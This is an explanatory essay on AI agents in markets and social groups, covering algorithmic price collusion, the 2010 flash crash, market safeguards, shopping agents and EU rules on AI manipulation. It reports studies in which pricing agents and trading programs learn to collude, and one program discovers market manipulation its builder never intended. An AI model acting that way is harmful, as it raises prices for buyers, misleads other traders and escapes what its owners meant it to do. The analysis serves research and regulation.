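A market is a group of traders, and each agent sees only part of it. A trading agent sees past prices and some pending orders, but not what other traders plan to do, how much they can afford to lose, or what price would make them sell.

Those hidden facts determine the agent's price impact, which is how far its own trades move the price. Suppose a share costs 100, and each share the agent buys raises the price by 0.01 in normal trading but by 0.05 when few others are trading. Buying 200 shares in normal trading raises the price to 102 and costs about 200 more than it would at the starting price. When few others are trading, the same purchase raises the price to 110 and costs about 1,000 more. An agent that assumes normal trading in the second case underestimates its effect fivefold, and other traders may mistake the 10% rise for a sign of good news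 about the company.

Past trades can mislead the agent too. If it usually bought when good news was already lifting the price, it will attribute the whole rise to its own orders. Randomizing the timing of its orders would help separate their effect from that of the news, but data from calm days are of little use for predicting what happens in a crisis. Visible orders are also unreliable because their owners can cancel them. An agent can protect itself by trading in small pieces and stopping if the price moves more than it predicted.

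### Can pricing agents keep prices high without agreeing to?

Sellers who secretly agree to keep prices high are colluding, which is usually illegal. Algorithmic collusion is a looser term for pricing programs that reach similarly high prices when nobody designed them to. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known early demonstration. Its pricing programs used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for each price it could charge, updates the scores from experience, and occasionally tries something else. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price.

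Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used the same simulated market with two sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit. Their formula for demand gives these profits per period:

| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47, the competitive price | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92, the price a monopolist would choose | 34 | 34 |
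| A cuts to 1.66 while B stays at 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

Cutting its price earns A an extra 7 in the first period. If B responds by returning to the competitive price and A follows, A earns about 12 less in every later period than it did before the cut. A seller that expects this response has a reason not to cut its price, and buyers pay about 30% more than they would under competition.

Critics doubted that Q-learning would cause this in practice, because it needs long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit it. Language models avoid the first problem because they are already trained. Fish and colleagues gave each seller a copy of GPT-4 and told it to maximise long-run profit. Each agent saw the prices and its own sales and profits for up to the last 100 periods, and wrote notes for its next decision. The instructions didn't mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a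 program.

The experiment compared two versions of the instructions, each in 21 runs of 300 periods. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other said that charging less than the competitor usually means selling more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but they were much higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price. An owner could therefore raise prices for customers by adding an innocent-looking sentence to the agent's instructions.

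One possible reason is that the agents wanted to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences in their notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, which led it to set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that worrying about price wars can raise prices. It is less clear how much of the original effect this worry explains, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the notes mentioned a price war.

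Language models may also keep prices high by avoiding competition with each other. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to supply and divided the market among themselves.

### Would this happen outside a simulation?

In further tests, Fish and colleagues found that the results held when demand was noisy or unequal, when the sellers used different algorithms, and when the agents ran on the newer GPT-5.2. The high prices are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one old model competing against itself.

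High prices are easier to maintain when there are only two sellers and no new competitors. A real shop may face dozens of rivals, and a newcomer can win customers by charging less, so evidence from real markets is more important than another simulation. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) of German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, margins rose when both appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This pattern would be expected under collusion, although the researchers had to infer who used the software from how prices changed.

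Fish and colleagues also cite evidence that markups, the gap between price and cost, grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This evidence is weaker, since firms that already expected to raise their prices may have been more likely to buy the software. The risk is most credible where a few sellers watch one another's prices closely, and least credible where new sellers can easily enter the market.

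### Can trading agents collude or mislead?

Traders with private information can also gain by holding back. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth 1.20 more than its current price. Each share either trader buys raises the price by 0.01, and both pay the final price.

- If they compete, each buys 40 units. The price rises by 0.80 and each makes 16.
- If they hold back, each buys 30 units. The price rises by 0.60 and each makes 18.

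Holding back is hard to sustain, because either trader could make about 20 by buying 45 units while the other still buys 30. Holding back also harms other people. Those who sell to the two traders receive less, and everyone else sees a less accurate price, which ends up 0.60 below the share's value instead of 0.40.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found that trading programs can learn this kind of restraint. Its simulated traders used reinforcement learning and earned more than competition would allow, without any agreement, communication or intent. According to Fair Observer, this can happen because the programs learn to punish one another for trading too aggressively, much like the pricing programs, or because they all learn the same bias. For example, if an aggressive trade happens to lose money, each program may give up on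 such trades too soon.

The remedy depends on whether the programs share a bias or punish one another. Using different learning methods might prevent a shared bias, but it would not necessarily stop the punishment.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires an agreement and wrongdoing requires intent. He has a point about the word "collusion", and it matters in court, but a pension fund that sells its shares too cheaply loses the same amount whatever we call the cause. The simplicity of the simulated market is a better reason for caution. In a real market, other informed traders could notice that the share was cheap and keep buying until its price matched its value.

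Agents can also profit by giving others a false impression of supply or demand. Mizuta (2020) let a program search for profitable strategies in an artificial market, and the program discovered market manipulation, which its builder had not intended. The simulation doesn't show how often such strategies would keep working in a real market, where other traders adapt and exchanges look for manipulation.

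### How one sale became a crash

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. Traders were already nervous about economic news from Europe, and buyers were becoming scarce. Then one firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth more than $4 billion, according to Chilton's *Crash Cart* (2010). Chilton, a commissioner at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, one of the two US regulators that investigated, stressed that there was no single culprit.

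The official findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* explain how the sale sped itself up. The program was designed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, bought some of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth. In one 14-second period, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

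The program sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. The same firm had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, using both manual trading and programs that took account of price and time.

The program failed because it could observe how much others were trading but not how much they were willing to buy and keep. One of the lessons reprinted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) is that high volume is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb a large order. The program would have been safer if it had also slowed down when the price fell.

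### Why similar agents amplify a shock

Suppose ten agents each hold 60 shares in a company and sell them all once the price has fallen by a set amount. The price has just fallen by 1 for a reason unrelated to the agents. The table shows the total fall if every agent sells after a fall of 1, and if one sells after a fall of 1, another after a fall of 2, and so on up to 10.

| | Normal trading (0.01 per unit) | Few other traders (0.05 per unit) |
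|---|---|---|
| All ten agents sell after a fall of 1 | 7 | 31 |
| Each agent waits for a different fall | 1.6 | 31 |

In normal trading, variety among the agents stops a price fall almost immediately, because the first agent's sale doesn't lower the price enough to trigger the next. When there are few other traders, each sale triggers more sales and variety no longer helps. Regulators who want to prevent a crash therefore have to consider both how similar the agents are and whether anyone will keep buying.

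Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that AI agents could cause a "market meltdown" by all reacting to a signal the same way (The Next Web, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). Her concern is reasonable because copies of one language model already tend to make the same choice when they compete for a limited resource.

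The newest official assessment is the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November. It says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control individual agents and their interactions. But the Bank considers the use of AI agents in the most important financial functions limited so far, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

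A survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority supports this. Among firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story, reports that fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within a year. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from about 100 firms describing their own practices.

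Firms may come to act alike even if they don't let agents trade, because many rely on the same suppliers. According to 凤凰网, third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. If one supplier's update makes a risk model too pessimistic, several banks that use the model may decide to sell on the same morning, even if a person approves every trade.

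Nobody yet knows how language-model traders would behave in a crisis. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, launched a simulation called *Project Logos* in June 2026 to study this. It will compare portfolio managers run by language models with ones that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike.

### Can a small intervention improve a market?

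**Rewarding price cuts.** An online marketplace can make collusion harder by showing the cheaper seller more prominently. In the two-seller example, if both charge 1.92 and the platform starts hiding the more expensive seller, A can raise its profit from 34 to about 54 by cutting its price by a penny. Without the rule, the best possible cut raised A's profit only to 41. But if B matches the cut in the next period, A's advantage disappears.

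Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied rules of this kind in theory and in simulations with Q-learning sellers. They found that the rules could help buyers, but a platform might have to consider past prices and favour some sellers over others. For example, it could let a seller who cut its price keep some advantage in later periods, so that rivals could not cancel the reward immediately.

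Hiding sellers keeps some buyers from the product they would have preferred. By the usual measure of buyers' welfare in this model, hiding one of the two sellers leaves buyers worse off unless the price falls from 1.92 to below about 1.75. The platform may also prefer high prices if it earns a percentage of each sale. The rule is promising, but it needs testing with real sellers and buyers.

**Requiring firms to keep offering to trade.** A market maker is a firm that offers both to buy and to sell, which makes trading easier for others. An exchange can require a designated market maker to keep making these offers, often in return for lower fees or other benefits. Venkataraman and Waisburd (2007) found that less actively traded shares on the Paris exchange were easier to trade if they had a designated market maker. Companies chose whether to have one, so part of the difference may come from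 the kinds of companies that did.

The 2010 crash showed how requiring market makers to post offers can fail. Some had met the requirement with offers to buy at a penny or sell at $100,000, which they never expected anyone to accept. When the other offers vanished, automated orders traded at those prices. US regulators banned such offers later that year by requiring market makers to stay within a set distance of the current price. A firm facing heavy losses may still choose to break the rule or leave the market.

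Pausing trade gives people time to find out what is happening and decide whether to buy. During the 2010 crash, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures contract for five seconds. The contract's price steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and many individual shares kept falling because the pause covered only the futures market.

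A trading halt can also cause the panic it is meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Traders who feared being unable to sell had a reason to sell early. The rule ended trading early on two of its first four days, once within half an hour of the opening, and the authorities then suspended it. The market might have fallen sharply anyway, but setting the second threshold so close to the first probably made the fall worse.

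The Bank of England is exploring "kill switches" that would stop automated trading in an emergency, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). Although it is sensible to stop one faulty agent, stopping all of them at once might remove most of the buyers as well as the sellers. Regulators would therefore need to know who would still be trading afterwards.

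### What happens when agents shop for people?

Agents that buy on people's behalf can also weaken competition simply by choosing badly. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which some agents represented customers and others businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result when search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the number of options grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times more valuable than a better offer.

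If real shopping agents behave like this, businesses will compete on speed instead of price or quality. A platform could collect offers for a few seconds and show them together in random order. This would remove the reward for speed, although an agent might still favour whichever offer it read first.

The quality of the agent can also determine who gets the better deal. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had language models negotiate purchases for simulated buyers and sellers. Some models got much better prices than others, and some made costly mistakes such as exceeding the buyer's budget. People who could afford only a weaker agent might therefore pay more for the same product and might never find out.

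### When is moving a price illegal?

Moving a price is not illegal in itself, because any large order does it. A pension fund that buys a million shares may push the price up a long way, but it wants the shares and would rather pay less. Manipulation usually involves trades or orders meant to mislead others or create an artificial price.

US law makes this distinction largely through intent. Spoofing, for example, means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can trade with it. Ordinary traders cancel orders all the time because prices change, so a cancellation alone is weak evidence of spoofing. EU and UK rules rely more on effects, and also cover orders likely to give a false or misleading signal, unless the trader had a legitimate reason and followed accepted practice.

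Intent is easier to establish when a person designed the strategy. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing that they said had contributed to the 2010 crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. How much he contributed to the crash is disputed, but investigators had messages in which he asked for software that would cancel his orders when the market came close to them.

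A learning agent may leave no such messages. Its owner asks for profit, and the agent finds that profitable price movements follow certain orders. It may have no concept of misleading anyone, and the owner may not know what it has learned. The agent's written reasoning can provide clues, but it may be incomplete or may not reflect what drove the decision.

Collusion raises a similar problem. US competition law generally prohibits it only when the firms have an agreement, so pricing agents that only react to one another's public prices may harm buyers without breaking that law. But ignorance may not protect the agents' owners. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports a similar warning from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee,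 that heads of trading will be responsible if an AI strategy goes wrong.

An investigator could test what an agent's orders are for by rerunning it from an earlier point, as Fish and colleagues did with their pricing agents, and changing one thing, such as whether other traders can see its orders. An agent that is trying to buy the shares still has a reason to place its orders when they are hidden, so if the tested agent stops placing them, it was probably using them to influence other traders. A court would still have to decide whether the owner knew what the agent was doing, or should have run the same test before letting it trade.

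## Who decides what counts as an improvement, and what rules apply?

Whoever runs a steering agent usually decides what counts as an improvement. Letting the affected people vote is often fairer. One experiment showed that an AI system can design rules that win such votes, but a majority can still neglect minorities and outsiders. The law gives individuals some protection against deception and serious harm, but does much less about small harms spread across a whole group.

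### Why "better for the group" needs a choice

Suppose an agent can leave four people earning 10 each, or change who works with whom so that they earn 25, 15, 5 and 1. The table compares these outcomes, assuming that people vote for whichever pays them more.

| Way of judging | Equal outcome (10, 10, 10, 10) | Unequal outcome (25, 15, 5, 1) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total earnings | 40 | 46 | Unequal |
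| Earnings of the worst-off person | 10 | 1 | Equal |
| Majority vote | 2 votes | 2 votes | Tie |

More data wouldn't settle the disagreement, because each measure ignores something. The total ignores how earnings are divided, so it would be the same if one person earned 43 and the others 1 each. Looking only at the worst-off person would mean choosing 10 each over 100, 100, 100 and 9. A vote ignores how much people gain or lose. If the third person earned 11 instead of 5, the unequal outcome would win by three votes to one, even though the fourth person would still lose nine-tenths of their earnings.

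Sharing the gains could remove the conflict, since dividing 46 equally gives everyone 11.50, which is more than 10. But people who expect an equal share whatever they do may stop doing the work that produces the gains. The group therefore needs a rule that people accept and that still gives them a reason to contribute.

### An AI system that campaigns for votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to find such a rule. In each round of their game, four players received coins and chose how many to pay into a common fund, which then grew by 60%. One player always received 10 coins. The other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the group. A rule then divided the fund among the players.

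The researchers compared the AI's rule with three standard ones. Suppose the rich player receives 10 coins and pays in 5, while the other three players each receive 4 and pay in all 4. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Rich player gets back | Each poorer player gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | The same for everyone | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Proportional | By the number of coins each player paid in | 8.0 | 6.4 |
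| Relative | By the fraction of their own coins each player paid in | 3.9 | 7.8 |

All three rules have drawbacks. Under the equal rule, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin paid in, and contributions fell over time. The proportional rule makes contributing profitable for everyone but preserves the initial inequality. The relative rule helps the poorer players, but in this example the rich player would lose money by contributing any amount. Real rich players also contributed less under this rule when the others were poorer.

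Like the common-pool planner, the AI system learned from virtual players that imitated people. These players tended to vote for whichever rule had paid them more relative to the coins they received. The AI system was trained only to win their votes against the relative rule, the strongest rival.

New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule. They voted on which rule to use in a final set of rounds, which also counted towards their pay.

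| Rival | Share of votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal rule | 66% |
| Proportional rule | 61% |
| Relative rule | 55% |
| Rule trained on simulated players who only maximised their earnings | 57% |
| Human referees | 62% |

The human referees were a serious test, because they had played the game before, trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. The AI's rule beat the relative rule only narrowly, however. When the players' starting coins were most unequal, it got 47% of the votes, which was not reliably different from a tie.

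The winning rule was similar to the relative rule, but it gave almost nothing to players who paid in less than about half their coins. It therefore compensated people for a poor start and punished free-riding.

### Is a majority vote fair?

A majority can vote for a rule that makes a minority worse off. When players started with unequal numbers of coins, about 77% of the poorer players preferred the AI's rule to the proportional rule, but only 22% of the rich players did. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but reply that the disadvantaged were the majority in their game and that designers could add protections for minorities to the AI's goal, as many countries do in law.

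A minority can sometimes also protect itself by withholding something the majority needs. The rule trained on earnings-maximising players paid mainly the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one. But the rich players soon stopped contributing, so everyone suffered and the rule lost the vote. A poor minority may lack this protection because it may have nothing the majority needs.

Voters may also fail to foresee a rule's effects. The players in this experiment were better informed than most voters, since they had tried both options. But ten rounds can't reveal harm that first appears in the twentieth, and training an agent to win votes doesn't teach it to avoid such harm. A later vote would help if the group can still undo the damage.

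People outside the vote are harder to protect. Suppose 1,000 drivers vote to send traffic through a village of 100 people. Giving the villagers a vote would be fairer, but they would still lose 1,000 to 100. They need a limit on traffic or a right to compensation that the drivers can't vote away.

Voting also leaves researchers with part of the choice of welfare measure. *Deep mechanism design* points out that they still decide whose votes to collect and how to combine them. It adds that votes alone leave out deliberation, in which people might change their minds or think of a better option. It suggests choosing participants more carefully, using better voting rules, or selecting representatives at random.

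Even so, a vote can reveal preferences that an operator would otherwise miss. In the later common-pool experiments, for example, players preferred a simple formula to a planner that earned them more. Koster and colleagues see their method as a way to develop proposals for elected people to adopt or reject. They say their results don't justify letting AI systems govern.

### Which safeguards protect whom?

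No single safeguard protects everyone whom a steering agent might affect.

| Safeguard | What it protects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | A person's choice about taking part | People affected through someone else |
| Disclosure | A person's ability to judge who is influencing them and why | People who know about the influence but can't avoid it |
| Right to refuse or leave | People who dislike what the agent does | People who can't afford to leave, and those they leave behind |
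| Limits on reach | Everyone outside the limit if the agent is wrong | Everyone inside it |
| Independent review | People who can't judge the risks themselves | Risks that the reviewers also overlook |
| A way to reverse the intervention | The group's freedom to change its mind | Lasting changes, such as a lost habit |

Consent is the most familiar rule, but it is hard to apply when an intervention also affects people who weren't asked. If a bot offers a player the chance to cut ties with a defector, the player can refuse, but the defector has no say. Similarly, a driver behind a controlled car can't opt out of the car's smoothing effect on traffic.

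Requiring consent from everyone affected would give each person a veto. If an intervention affects 100 people and each independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is only 0.6%. Doing nothing also affects people, because it denies the benefit to those who wanted the intervention.

A reasonable compromise is to let individuals refuse whatever the agent does to them directly, and let the group decide about shared effects. Anyone who could lose heavily needs separate protection. Independent review is useful, but it shouldn't replace the group's decision. For example, the university behind the secret Reddit experiment approved it, but the forum's users had no say.

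### What does the EU's manipulation ban cover?

The European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. A practice is illegal under this ban only if it meets all four conditions:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques are meant to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or have that effect, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
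4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission explains in its guidelines on the ban that a technique can count as "purposefully" manipulative even if no human intended it. The ban can therefore apply to an agent that learned to manipulate people because doing so raised its reward. It doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions. Telling people about the influence is not always a defence, because the ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist.

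One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise excessively without rest or water. If a heart attack is foreseeable and the provider has done nothing to prevent it, the chatbot is illegal even if the provider meant well. The ban does not cover lawful persuasion.

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding. Authorities must assess each case individually. National authorities enforce the ban, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

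The ban remains largely untested. About a year after it took effect, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action over the Act's prohibited practices. As of early December 2026, there still seems to be no public case about manipulation. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information under the Act, but its questions concern safety incidents at the companies.

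### When must a bot identify itself?

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has also required companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *AI Regulation Brings €15M Fines for Opaque Chatbots* (Chen, 2026). Separate duties cover deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

Companies must also mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). These marks can help a platform find AI-written posts, but readers learn nothing from them unless the platform displays them.

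A California law that took effect in 2019 is narrower than the EU's rules. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

### Which kinds of steering do these rules miss?

The manipulation ban is poorly suited to small harms that affect many people. If a navigation app added eight minutes to the daily journeys of 100,000 commuters, they would lose more than 13,000 hours a day in total, but no individual would suffer serious harm. The European Commission considers the number of people affected when judging whether harm is significant, but it also says that the effect on individuals must be material and significant. The app probably wouldn't be using a banned technique either, since it might simply be giving bad advice.

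Steering without deception can also fall outside the ban. An agent could divide a community through accurate recommendations about whom to meet, and every member might make an informed decision. The harm would come from the overall pattern of those decisions, which nobody chose.

Disclosure rules protect people who deal with an AI system directly. If an agent chooses whom to train as peer leaders, the leaders' friends hear the message from a person and may never learn that an agent shaped it. Labels on bots also don't prevent a false consensus, because they don't show that one operator runs many bots. Pricing agents raise a different problem, which falls mainly under competition law.

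The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to addressing harm to groups, because it requires the largest online services to assess and reduce risks to society. In August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot on the list of these services, as BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports. But the duties don't cover smaller services, such as an agent that a company builds for its own staff or one that someone runs in a small forum.

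### Can someone always be held responsible?

In *The Accountability Horizon*, published in April 2026, Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that it is sometimes impossible to divide responsibility fairly among people and AI agents. They require a fair division to meet four conditions:

- Only those who helped cause an outcome are responsible for it.
- Nobody's share of responsibility exceeds the probability they could have given the outcome when they acted.
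- At least one participant has more than a trivial share.
- The shares add up to 100%.

The problem arises in feedback loops, where people and agents react to one another. Most steering agents create such loops, because they watch how the group responds and then adjust. The paper measures an agent's autonomy as how often it acts in ways its supervisor would not approve, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. It argues that nobody in the loop can foresee certain joint outcomes with a probability above 1 − A, where A is the autonomy of the least autonomous agent in the loop.

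With n participants, the shares can therefore add up to at most n(1 − A). This is less than 100% whenever:

A > 1 − 1/n

Here n is the size of the smallest loop that includes both people and agents. Suppose a loop has three participants, and its least autonomous agent scores 0.9 for independent action and 0.8 for independent beliefs. That agent's autonomy is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, above the threshold of 0.67. Each participant can be at most 28% responsible, for a total of at most 84%, so at least 16% of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

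The arithmetic is correct, but the condition about foresight is too strict. Suppose someone drops a brick from a bridge, knowing it has a one-in-six chance of hitting a car, and it does. Under this condition, the person is at most 17% responsible, and nobody is responsible for the other 83%. Most people would hold the person fully responsible for taking the risk. The example involves no AI and no feedback loop, so the gap comes from the condition itself. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that responsibility can always be divided without such loops, but they assume that the participants' foresight adds up to at least 100%.

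The argument also seems to rest on a confusion between predicting an agent's actions and predicting their result. A manager may not know which shares a reckless trading agent will buy but still know that large losses are likely.

Its other assumptions exclude some important kinds of steering. The pattern of links must stay fixed, which rules out agents that change links. Feedback must settle into a single stable result, which may rule out market crashes. Each agent must behave approximately like a mixture of a policy that follows human wishes and a policy of its own, though the paper offers a version that relaxes this assumption.

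No real-world evidence supports the threshold yet. The researchers tested their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they acknowledge that this checks only whether the model is consistent. Autonomy is 0.175 in their hospital example, far below the threshold of 0.667, and 0.621 in their trading example, which is closer. They chose these values rather than measuring them.

Changing the conditions can weaken or remove the result. If the shares had to add up to only 80%, the threshold for a loop of three would rise from 0.67 to 0.73. If it were enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome, the impossibility would disappear. When courts can't divide a harm among defendants, joint liability already lets them hold each one liable for all of it.

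The paper is therefore a good argument against waiting until something goes wrong and then splitting the blame by who foresaw what. A better rule for agents that steer groups would name a responsible operator before the agent starts. Even if the operator can't predict what the agent will do, it can foresee the risk of running an unpredictable agent and decide not to run it.
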